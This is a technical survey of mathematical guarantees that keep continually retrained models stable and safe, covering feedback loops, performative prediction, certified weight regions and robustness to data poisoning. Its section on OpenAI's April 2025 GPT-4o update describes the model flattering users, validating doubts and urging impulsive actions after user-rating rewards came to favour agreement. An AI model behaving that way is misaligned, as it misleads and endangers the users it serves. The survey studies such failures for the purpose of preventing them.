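The guarantee also applies to each moment separately. If a model has an independent 1% chance of exceeding its limit at each of 134 updates, the chance that it does so at least once is 74%. A developer who needs a guarantee for the whole window can use an exit bound of the form (V(0) + cT)/λ, which is an intermediate step in the same proof.

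The theorem is also hard to carry over from continuous time to discrete updates. Where the curvature grows without limit and the gradient levels off, the theorem requires a learning rate that grows with the curvature, but discrete gradient descent needs a smaller step where the curvature is higher. The paper also proves NSS for a continuous-time version of heavy-ball momentum, but only for a fixed loss, so the result does not rule out the parametric resonance described earlier.

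### Inferring stability from recorded runs

The methods above need either equations for the system or known constants. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to infer stability from data alone. They study the stability of the controlled machine's state, not of the policy's parameters. They record M independent trajectories of N steps each and use a neural network to construct V. They then calculate the average change in V per step, plus a small penalty for being away from the target. Their theorem states that if the result is below −ε for some positive ε, and N is large enough, the average squared distance from the target eventually falls to zero. The stated confidence approaches 100% as M and N grow.

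However, the theorem's conditions contradict each other. In the published settings, the squared size of the state is capped at 1,000 and V is at most a times that size, so V never exceeds 1,000a. The penalty is never negative, so V must fall by at least ε per step on average. The theorem also requires N to be at least (1,000a + 5)/ε, so V would have to fall by at least 1,000a + 5 along a trajectory, which would make it negative. For example, with the smallest allowed a of 0.01 and the published ε of 0.0001, N would have to be at least 150,000 and V would have to fall by at least 15 from a maximum of 10. The same conflict arises for any other settings, so the theorem as stated cannot certify any controller.

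The experiment is separate evidence for the training method. Han and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using 20 trajectories of 250 steps for each policy update. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, trains the policy to reduce V. The resulting controller stabilised the cart and pole from several starting positions, while one trained with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, failed to stabilise the cart's position and left the pole oscillating. The published plots show individual runs, which don't give a reliable failure rate.

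### Dividing a failure budget

A bound on the exit probability accounts for random noise during the window but treats constants such as c as known. If a developer estimates c from data, the estimate may be too low. More data reduces the uncertainty about c but does not reduce the noise.

The developer can cover both by dividing the total failure budget, δ, into two shares:

δ = δ<sub>est</sub> + δ<sub>run</sub>

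Here δ<sub>est</sub> limits the chance that the estimated constants are wrong, and δ<sub>run</sub> limits the chance of an exit if they are right. The guarantee can fail only if at least one of these happens, so the chance of failure is at most δ<sub>est</sub> + δ<sub>run</sub>. This union bound holds even if the two events are dependent.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Han and colleagues use in their proof, can give the estimation share. If M independent measurements lie between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the measured one by β or more with probability at most exp(−2Mβ²).

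Suppose the developer does not know the noise variance, σ², in the flat-loss example. The developer can measure it by making two gradient estimates from separate batches at the same parameters and taking half their squared difference, which equals σ² on average. The developer takes 10,000 such measurements, all between 0 and 1, and their average is 0.08. With η = 0.1, V(0) = 0.1 and λ = 1, the exit bound over 100 updates is 0.1 plus the upper limit on σ².

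| Estimation share | Upper limit on σ² | Run share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.092 | 19.2% | 24.2% |
| 1% | 0.095 | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.099 | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.001% | 0.104 | 20.4% | 20.4% |

The best of these divisions gives only 0.1% to estimation. A much smaller estimation share raises the limit on σ² only slightly, because β depends on the logarithm of that share. An equal division would waste much of the budget.

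Each additional estimated constant, such as the curvature, needs its own share of the allowed failure probability, as does any sampling error in a certified region of weights. The developer must also choose M in advance, because checking repeatedly on live data would require sequential tests. Measurements at one parameter setting do not show how noisy the gradient is elsewhere in the permitted set.

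Comparing two batches cannot detect a consistent bias, because the bias cancels in the difference. In the flat direction, a bias of 0.05 would move the model by 0.5 over 100 updates, half the permitted distance. A flaw like the one in Composer's reward therefore needs a separate worst-case allowance.

If the constants stay valid, the estimation share counts once, while the run share counts again in every window. With 0.1% for estimation and 0.5% for each daily window, the total over 30 days is at most 15.1%. In a fleet of 1,000 controllers that rely on the same constants, a run share of 0.5% means at most five exits per window on average, but if the constants are wrong, all 1,000 lose their guarantee at once.

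## Accounting for models that change their own training data

The bounds so far assume limits on gradient error and drift that hold whatever the model does. A recommender can break this assumption. If it displays a video more prominently, people may watch that video for longer, and their viewing times become training data. The disturbance then depends on the model, so a guarantee also needs a limit on how strongly the data respond to changes in the model.

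### The small-gain condition

The model and its users form two systems that disturb each other. Let x be the model's largest deviation from its target during the window, and y the data's largest deviation from their usual pattern. If each system is input-to-state stable with a linear gain, then

x ≤ g₁y + a

y ≤ g₂x + b

The gains are g₁ and g₂, while a and b cover the starting deviations and any outside disturbances. Substituting the second line into the first gives x ≤ g₁g₂x + g₁b + a. If g₁g₂ is below 1, this becomes

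x ≤ (a + g₁b)/(1 − g₁g₂)

This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. As with the nested optimisation loops described earlier, the guarantee requires disturbances to shrink on each trip round the loop. The loop can multiply the effect of outside disturbances by 5 with a product of 0.8, or by 20 with a product of 0.95. If the product is 1 or more, the inequality sets no limit on x. The loop may still be stable, because the gains describe the worst case and the two effects may partly cancel.

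*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the theorem to any number of connected systems. For linear gains, the spectral radius of the gain matrix (the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues) must be below 1. Checking the systems in pairs is not enough. Suppose four recommenders learn from the same users, and each has a gain of 0.4 from each of the other three. The two gains in each pair multiply to 0.16, which is below 1, but the spectral radius of the full matrix is 1.2, so the condition fails.

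### Performative prediction

Predictions are performative if they influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a navigation app can make its recommended route slow by sending too many drivers along it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a condition under which repeated retraining settles down despite this influence. It depends on three quantities:

- **Data sensitivity, s:** moving the parameters by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most s. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
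- **Smoothness, L:** this now limits how fast the gradient changes with the data as well as with the parameters.
- **Curvature, μ:** the loss is strongly convex, as in the tracking bound.

Let Φ(θ) be the model that results from full retraining on the data that θ produces. The theorem states that for any two models,

‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = sL/μ

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single performatively stable point, which is a model that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. With ρ = 0.8, eleven rounds of retraining reduce the distance to this point at least tenfold.

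The proof is short if the optima lie inside the permitted region. Suppose θ and θ′ are 1 apart. Their data differ by at most s, so at any parameters the two average gradients differ by at most sL. At Φ(θ′), the gradient on the data from θ′ is zero, so the gradient on the data from θ has length at most sL. By strong convexity, that length is at least μ times the distance between Φ(θ′) and Φ(θ), so the two retrained models are at most sL/μ apart.

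This is a small-gain condition. The gain from the model to the data is s, the gain from the data to the next model is L/μ, and ρ is their product. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* likewise describes the condition as a requirement that the combined gains form a contraction.

A model that takes one gradient step per release, instead of retraining fully, follows the earlier tracking derivation with one extra term. The data's response can change the gradient by up to ρμ times the distance to the stable point, so the contraction factor rises from 1 − ημ to

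1 − ημ(1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and μ = 1, the factor is 0.98 for ρ = 0.8 and 1.02 for ρ = 1.2, the same two values of a as in the earlier comparison of finite-time and input-to-state stability. With ρ = 1.2, a guarantee can therefore still hold for a few dozen updates around a stable point, if one exists. With ρ = 0.8, if gradient errors are at most 0.05 and outside drift moves the stable point by 0.01 per update, the lasting bound is 0.75, compared with 0.15 without the feedback.

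Retraining can fail to settle when the data change abruptly in response to the model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model makes a single prediction, θ, between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. A school could produce this pattern by helping students whose predicted chance of graduating is below ½, if those students graduate only with help. A model trained on successful students predicts 1, so the school withholds help and they fail. The next model predicts 0, so the school helps and they succeed. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. Smaller updates reduce the swings. If each update moves the prediction only a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, the prediction eventually stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

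Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex, however weakly the data respond to the model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) proves convergence for losses that are not convex in the parameters, but under a different assumption about how the data respond.

A developer can sometimes calculate the sensitivity from facts about the application. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers a bank that lends to applicants above a credit-score threshold. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose loan decision changes. The sensitivity is therefore at most the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the probability by 0.2 and the density is at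 most 3, the sensitivity is at most 0.6.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use this figure, the sensitivity s, to study conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They measure changes in the data by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Once s reaches 1, any method with a finite sample must sometimes list every possible answer to guarantee the chosen probability at every stable point. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − s)². A system with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs about four times as much data as one without feedback, and a system with a sensitivity of 0.9 needs about a hundred times as much.

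### A recommender that predicts watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies feedback that may be too strong for the original theorem. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Let f(t) be the prediction after t rounds of retraining, and let f* be a "stable signal", such as the video's quality, that does not depend on the model. The average watch time is αf* + βf(t), where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. If the platform retrains with squared error and a penalty δ on large predictions, the next prediction is

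f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t))/(1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point only if the magnitude of β is below 1 + δ.

If β is 1.2 and there is no penalty, deviations grow by 20% per round, or about 6.2-fold in ten rounds. This may be acceptable over a short horizon. For example, a deviation that starts at 0.1 minutes stays below a 1-minute limit for 12 rounds. With a penalty (δ = 0.5), each round multiplies the deviation by 0.8, so about 11% of it remains after ten rounds.

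Training errors add to the deviation. If each round adds an error of up to w, the combined effect of these errors after ten rounds is at most 26w without the penalty. With the penalty, it never exceeds 5w.

The location of the fixed point also matters. If αf* is 1 minute, the fixed point without a penalty is −5 minutes, which is not a possible watch time. A prediction that starts at 5 minutes is 10 minutes away from it and grows to about 57 minutes after ten rounds. A developer would need to limit how far the model moves from the tested version, because the prediction cannot start close to this fixed point.

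With δ = 0.5, the fixed point is 3.3 minutes, but people then watch for 5 minutes. The penalty makes the model permanently underestimate watch time by a third. If the feedback is equally strong for all videos, their ranking still follows f*. That may be enough for a recommender, but an insulin pump could not use predictions this inaccurate.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of f* for any positive β, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence can be slow when the signal is weak. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, predictions that start at 90 degrees to the signal are guaranteed only to be within about 48 degrees of it after ten rounds.

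The developer needs to know β to choose a penalty. In Hardt's model, the developer can calculate it from three successive versions, because the ratio of the second change to the first is β/(1 + δ). Starting from a prediction of 1 minute with δ = 0.5, the next two predictions are about 1.47 and 1.84 minutes. The changes are 0.47 and 0.37 and their ratio is 0.8, so β is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

Drift from outside causes can distort this estimate. If αf* falls by 0.1 minutes before the second retraining, the third prediction is about 1.77. The estimated β is then 0.99, which would lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the platform needs no penalty. Hardt notes that a developer cannot identify β from a single sequence of versions when the environment changes, unless they know more about those changes.

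### When people respond slowly

At Cursor's fastest cycle for Composer, ten rounds would take about two days, but users may take weeks to adjust to a new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj modelled such delays in 2022 by letting the data move only part of the way to a full response in each round. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) likewise treats the population as a system that changes over time and forms a feedback loop with the learner.

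Suppose the data move a tenth of the way in each round. In the watch-time example without a penalty, the growth factor becomes 0.9 + 0.1β. For β = 1.2 it is 1.02, so deviations still grow, but by a factor of about 1.22 over ten rounds instead of 6.2.

Delay can stabilise feedback in the opposite direction, such as when drivers abandon a route because the app recommends it. With β = −1.2, the predictions overshoot further in each round if the response is immediate, but converge if it is delayed, because the factor is then 0.78.

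Short tests mislead in either case. A one-round test of the watch-time system would measure a feedback strength of 0.12, a tenth of its eventual value, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the loop was safely stable.

### Retraining on generated data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which influence their own training data when text they generate enters the next training set. Let λ be the share of generated text in each round's training data, with the rest fresh text from a fixed source. If training reproduces the data's next-word probabilities exactly, each round multiplies the model's error by λ. With 10% fresh text, the error falls to 35% of its original size after ten rounds and to a tenth after 22.

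Developers often add new data to the old instead of replacing it, which makes the correction much slower. Suppose the first training set is as large as each later addition, and 10% of every addition is fresh. After ten rounds, about 81% of the original error remains. Fresh text still corrects the model eventually, but reducing the error tenfold takes about 15 billion rounds, which is beyond any realistic horizon.

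In Hardt's model, nothing changes when there is no fresh text (λ = 1), because each version exactly copies the one before. But earlier studies that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model. Finite samples help explain the difference because they introduce a new error into each copy. If each round adds an error of up to w, the total after T rounds without fresh text can reach Tw. With 10% fresh text, the total stays below 10w for any number of rounds.

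### Stability for a mixture of models

If ρ is above 1, a stable model can be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is PPAD-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method. If the data respond abruptly, a stable model may not exist, as in the school example.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the developer choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single alternative would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a random choice among all T versions of a no-regret learner is stable up to an error of

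Regret(T)/T

A no-regret learner's total regret against the best fixed model grows more slowly than T for any sequence of losses, including losses that an adversary chooses after seeing the current model. The guarantee therefore holds however the data respond to the model. Each example is drawn at random from the current model's data, so the differences between sampled and average losses cancel out in expectation.

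For gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes, the error falls like 1/√T if the loss is convex and like (log T)/T if it is strongly convex. The table assumes that gradients have length at most 1, that any two permitted parameter settings are at most 1 apart, and that μ = 1 in the strongly convex case.

| Updates | Error bound, convex loss | Error bound, strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
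| 16 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 134 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The result bounds an average over all versions of the model, but not the latest version, which developers normally deploy. As with any regret bound, a low average can still include a few very poor updates. To use the guarantee as stated, a developer would have to keep every version and select one at random for each decision, and safety tests would have to cover all of them, including the earliest.

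A stable mixture can also perform poorly. In the school example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest brings the prediction close to ½, and the resulting mixture is stable. But each outcome is still 0 or 1, so nearly every prediction is wrong by about ½.

The number of deployments can also be a problem. For a convex loss, the bound above needs 22,500 updates to reach an error of 0.01. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that needs n log(1/ε) deployments for n parameters and an error of ε, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That is about 46 deployments for ten parameters and an error of 0.01, but it would be billions for a language model with billions of parameters.

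If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of this method's mixture gives a single stable model that the developer can deploy and test. Both papers assume a convex loss, but the losses of large neural networks are not convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture has a stability error of at least ¼.

### Stable points that do harm

Stability means only that retraining a model on the data it produces would not change it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this makes stability easier to verify than optimality. A developer can check stability using only the data the model produces, but proving optimality requires comparing the model with every other model on the data that each would produce.

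A loan model can be stable and still cause harm. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at a normal interest rate and a 30% chance at a high one. If the model predicts 30%, the bank charges the high rate, which makes the prediction accurate. If it predicts 10%, the bank charges the normal rate, and the prediction is again accurate. Both predictions are stable, but the first triples the borrower's chance of default. A proof that the model stays near its current stable point can therefore hold even when the model is making the harmful prediction.

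Retraining can even converge to the model with the highest loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen when ρ is between ½ and 1, where the retraining theorem guarantees convergence. For example, suppose the loss is ½θ² − zθ, where z is the data, and the model makes z equal to 0.8θ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ converges to zero. But the loss on the data that the model produces is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero, so every round increases this loss.

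Perdomo and colleagues show that if a unit change in the data changes the loss by at most c, every stable point is within 2cs/μ of every optimum. When feedback is weak, a stable point is therefore nearly optimal for the chosen loss. The bound does not help if the loss omits the harm, as the bank's loss does when it measures only prediction accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

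OpenAI trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a main signal, which subtracts 1 point for each unit of sycophancy, and user ratings, which add 2. Ratings start with no weight, and two separate changes each raise their weight by 20 percentage points. Each change passes a test on its own because an extra unit of sycophancy still lowers the reward by 0.4 points. Together they raise the weight of ratings to 40%, and an extra unit of sycophancy then raises the reward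 by 0.2 points.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Evaluations on fixed datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward signal, so it was a poor check on whether those ratings were misleading.

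This was a biased disturbance, but OpenAI's account does not describe a runaway loop. The harm followed a single update, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model on responses to its sycophantic answers. A guarantee against the failure would have needed figures that OpenAI's accounts do not give:

| Quantity | What a guarantee would have needed | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| State and permitted set | A measure of sycophancy and a maximum acceptable level | No release test tracked it |
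| Disturbance | A limit on how much more ratings reward agreement than they should | Ratings can favour agreeable answers |
| Gain | How far a given bias in the reward moves the model's behaviour | The changes together probably weakened the main signal |
| Users' response | How ratings and requests change as people get used to the model | The update did not fully account for it |
| Horizon | How long the model may run before someone checks it | The rollback began four days after the release did |

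The users' response would have been especially hard to measure before release. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. A brief trial can show whether people like an agreeable answer today, but not whether they will come to rely on such answers or how that would change their later ratings.

Restoring an earlier version also resets only part of the loop. The parameters return to their old values, but users' habits and the ratings they gave in the meantime remain. If a developer trained the next update on those ratings, the new window would begin with a disturbance left over from the previous one.

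## Confining neural network weights to a certified region

The earlier bounds depend on limits on gradient error, drift and users' responses, and the GPT-4o episode shows how hard it can be to establish those limits before release. Two methods for neural networks work directly with the weights. One finds a region in which every model meets a specification, then pulls back any update that would leave it. The other calculates every set of weights that training could reach in T updates if someone altered part of the data.

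### Projection onto a safe region

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region of weights that contains the current model and in which every model meets a specification, such as 90% average accuracy on a previously learned task. A region containing only the current model qualifies if that model meets the specification, but it leaves no room to learn, so the aim is to find a large region.

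Once the developer has a region, enforcing it takes one extra operation per update:

θ(k+1) = Π(θ(k) − η(∇f<sub>k</sub>(θ(k)) + e(k)))

The projection, Π, replaces any weights outside the region with the nearest ones inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit, so projection clips each weight to its limits. If a weight's upper limit is 1.2 and an update would raise it to 1.4, the weight becomes 1.2.

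Confining the weights to a certified box gives a guarantee that holds for any number of updates, any training method and any data, even data chosen by an attacker. It needs no limit on curvature, gradient error or drift. The hard part is proving that every model in the box meets the specification.

### Interval bound propagation with two weights

Interval bound propagation supplies that proof by passing ranges of numbers through the network. The earlier two-weight policy multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both weights starting at 1. Suppose the specification requires an output between 0.5 and 1.5 for an input of 1, which is the same as the earlier limit of 0.125 on the loss.

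If both weights may vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the first layer's output also lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The second layer multiplies this output by its weight, b, so the final output lies between 0.81 and 1.21. Every pair of weights in this box therefore meets the specification.

For large matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster formula based on midpoints and half-widths. Here the midpoint of the output is 1 × 1 = 1, and the half-width is

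1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21

The formula gives a range of 0.79 to 1.21, slightly wider than the true one. Overestimating the range can make the method reject a good box, but never accept a bad one. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. For functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, the method only evaluates the two ends of a range. For a classifier, an example passes if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

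In the two-weight example, the largest square box that passes has a half-width of about 0.22. The earlier guarantee for the same policy lasted only about 90 updates and covered gradient errors of up to 0.25. With projection, the same limit holds indefinitely and for gradient errors of any size.

The box contains only some of the acceptable models. The weights a = 10 and b = 0.1 also give an output of 1, but no box can follow the curve that connects them to the starting point.

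Intervals also don't capture how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a later layer subtracts one copy of the first layer's output from another. The true result is always zero, but the interval calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up in a network with many layers.

### Enlarging the box

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size of the box − λ × (shortfall from the specification in the worst case)

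The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting the penalty rate λ, which rises while the box violates the specification and falls when the box satisfies it with a margin. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A final check using accuracy itself is essential because the search can end on a box that violates the specification.

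A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, the square box has an area of about 0.20. A box that lets weight a move by 0.4 and weight b by only 0.07 has an area of about 0.11, but it is the better choice if the next task needs a = 1.4.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same problem in practice. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. The later growth seemed to be mostly in weights that barely affect the output. They therefore save boxes at regular intervals and let the learner choose among them.

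A small sample of data from the next task helps much more, because the developer can then freeze the weights that matter least to that task and enlarge the box only for the rest. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. Freezing weights without the sample raised it to about 39% at best, while freezing 82.5% of the weights with the sample raised it to 73%. Results varied widely between runs. For a deployed model, recent data could serve as the sample if drift is gradual.

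### The correction for a finite sample

The specification covers average performance on all the data a task could produce, but the developer can check only a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the estimation share in the earlier failure budget. With 10,000 independent examples and an accepted 1% chance that the certificate is wrong, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% requires a worst-case accuracy of 91.5% on the sample. With 200 examples, the margin is 10.7 points, so even a perfect score cannot certify 90%.

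A single correction can cover every model in the box. Interval bound propagation checks, for each example, whether all those models classify it correctly. The share of examples that pass is an ordinary average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. This works only if the developer chose the box without using those examples, since otherwise the box may be fitted to them. Certifying ten saved boxes on the same 10,000 examples also requires dividing the 1% failure probability among them, which raises the margin to 1.9 points.

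The certificate applies only to the data distribution the sample was drawn from. If the old task changes, accuracy can fall below the guaranteed level even while the weights stay in the box.

### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns five pairs of handwritten digits one pair at a time. The network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and the box covered all of its weights. After the network learned each pair, they computed a new box and kept only its overlap with the earlier boxes, so all the earlier guarantees still held.

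In the easiest version, the network knew which pair each image belonged to, and it stayed accurate on earlier tasks with every continual-learning method. In the two harder versions, the network had to choose among all the digits so far or tell odd from even without knowing the pair, and accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The box method performed about as well as methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it, often produced boxes too small to allow much learning.

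Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the box method, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Computing the box took 13 of those 43 seconds.

In Split-CIFAR10, a similar test with photographs, a larger network, ResNet18, was trained on the first task, and then only its final classifier was updated. The results were broadly similar. When the network had to tell animals from other objects, the box method was more accurate than competing methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved in practice.

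The language experiments used embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from these embeddings, computed a box for that layer, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. They also adapted a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. In both cases the method gave useful guarantees for the original task, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new task.

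The language models stayed frozen in all of these experiments. The results therefore support guarantees for a small classifier on fixed features, but not for a system like Composer, where training changes all the weights.

### SafeAdapt

A guarantee of average accuracy can hide a few dangerous errors. It is also harder to apply to a policy, because the policy's actions determine which states it visits. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) deals with both problems by listing every state in which some action is unsafe and requiring a safe action in each, so the guarantee holds whichever states the policy visits.

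The developer must supply a rule that identifies unsafe actions, such as stepping into a hole from a neighbouring square. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, so the list can be complete.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy already meets the safety condition below in every listed state.
- The deployed policy always takes its most probable action.

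The safety condition requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. For M = 2, the threshold is two thirds. At least one safe action must then have a probability above one third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the most probable action is safe. A simple majority would not be enough, because the policy takes the single most probable action. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions total 0.61, but the policy takes the unsafe one.

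SafeAdapt uses interval bound propagation to find a box of weight values for which the condition holds in every listed state. It then trains the policy on a new task and clips the weights to this box after each update.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The policy learned one 4 × 4 map and then adapted to another with holes in different places. They compared it with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit on them. The table gives averages over ten runs.

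| Policy | Listed states with a safe action (old map) | Fully safe episodes (old map) | Reward (old map) | Success rate (new map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained updates | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The spread of the results implies that each run was either entirely safe or entirely unsafe on the old map, so 0.10 means one run in ten. Unconstrained training preserved safe behaviour in 88% of the listed states, but one wrong step on the agent's route can end an episode in a hole.

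The advantage was smaller in a second game, Poisoned Apple, where every method's episodes on the old task were safe. The other two methods chose unsafe actions in about 7% of the listed states but did not encounter those states during the test. On an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake map, SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new one fell to 0.88, while the other two methods stayed at 1.00.

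In Frozen Lake, the guarantee covers only the old map, so a policy whose weights stay in the certified region may still walk into a hole on the new one. The policy can behave differently on each map because its input includes a label for the current one. Many deployed systems have no such label. A language model fits the theorem's assumptions even less well, because developers cannot list every dangerous conversation and the model usually generates words partly at random.

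### Abstract Gradient Training

Abstract Gradient Training starts from the training process. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to determine what weights training could have produced if someone had altered up to n examples in each batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a general framework that also covers deleted and replaced examples.

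The algorithm carries a box of possible weights through training:

1. It starts with a box of zero width at the initial weights.
2. For each example in a batch, it uses intervals to bound the network's output and then the gradient, for all weights in the current box.
3. It finds the highest and lowest average gradient that any permitted alteration could produce, separately for each weight.
4. It moves the lower end of each weight's range by −η times the highest average gradient, and the upper end by −η times the lowest.
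5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for T updates.

As a simple example of step 3, suppose four examples give gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some weight, and someone may have deleted one of them. The average of the remaining three lies between 2 and 3.67. If someone could instead replace an example, the average could change without limit, so training must then clip each gradient to a maximum size.

After T updates, the box contains every set of weights training could have reached. Another round of interval bound propagation shows which predictions are the same for all of these weights. The calculation assumes that the alterations do not affect the initial weights, the order of the data, or settings such as the step size.

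Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They first trained it without scans that show drusen, a type of deposit in the retina, and then updated only the last dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy remained above that of the original network. They also updated the dense layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Its guaranteed error rose quickly as they allowed larger label errors.

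In a test on handwritten digits, Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds, while a method that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote took about 20 hours. The voting method gave stronger guarantees at every level of corruption tested.

### How the bound grows with T

In an experiment on household electricity use, the guaranteed range for the model's error widened as training went on, and it widened faster with a larger step size. The earlier one-parameter model, with loss (μ/2)(θ − θ*)², shows why this happens even when training is stable. Suppose altered data can change the gradient by up to e in either direction. The true range of possible weights has a width w that follows

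w(k+1) = (1 − ημ)w(k) + 2ηe

The interval method instead gives

w(k+1) = (1 + ημ)w(k) + 2ηe

The sign changes because the method treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated. For this loss, a higher weight always has a higher gradient, which pulls it back towards the optimum. The interval calculation pairs the highest weight with the lowest gradient, so the contraction becomes an expansion. The table uses η = 0.1, μ = 1 and e = 0.05 from the earlier tracking example.

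| Updates | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 11.6 |
| 134 | 0.10 | About 35,000 |

More exact methods track the relationship between weights and gradients. Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 examples in 14 batches and allowed for one wrong label. The interval method took two seconds, and the widths of its ten ranges totalled 339.7. Treating the whole training run as one exact optimisation problem reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. When they tried every possible wrong label, the resulting weights reached the limits of these narrower ranges, so the ranges could not be any tighter. The exact problem grows with the network size, the batch size and the number of updates, which rules it out for large models.

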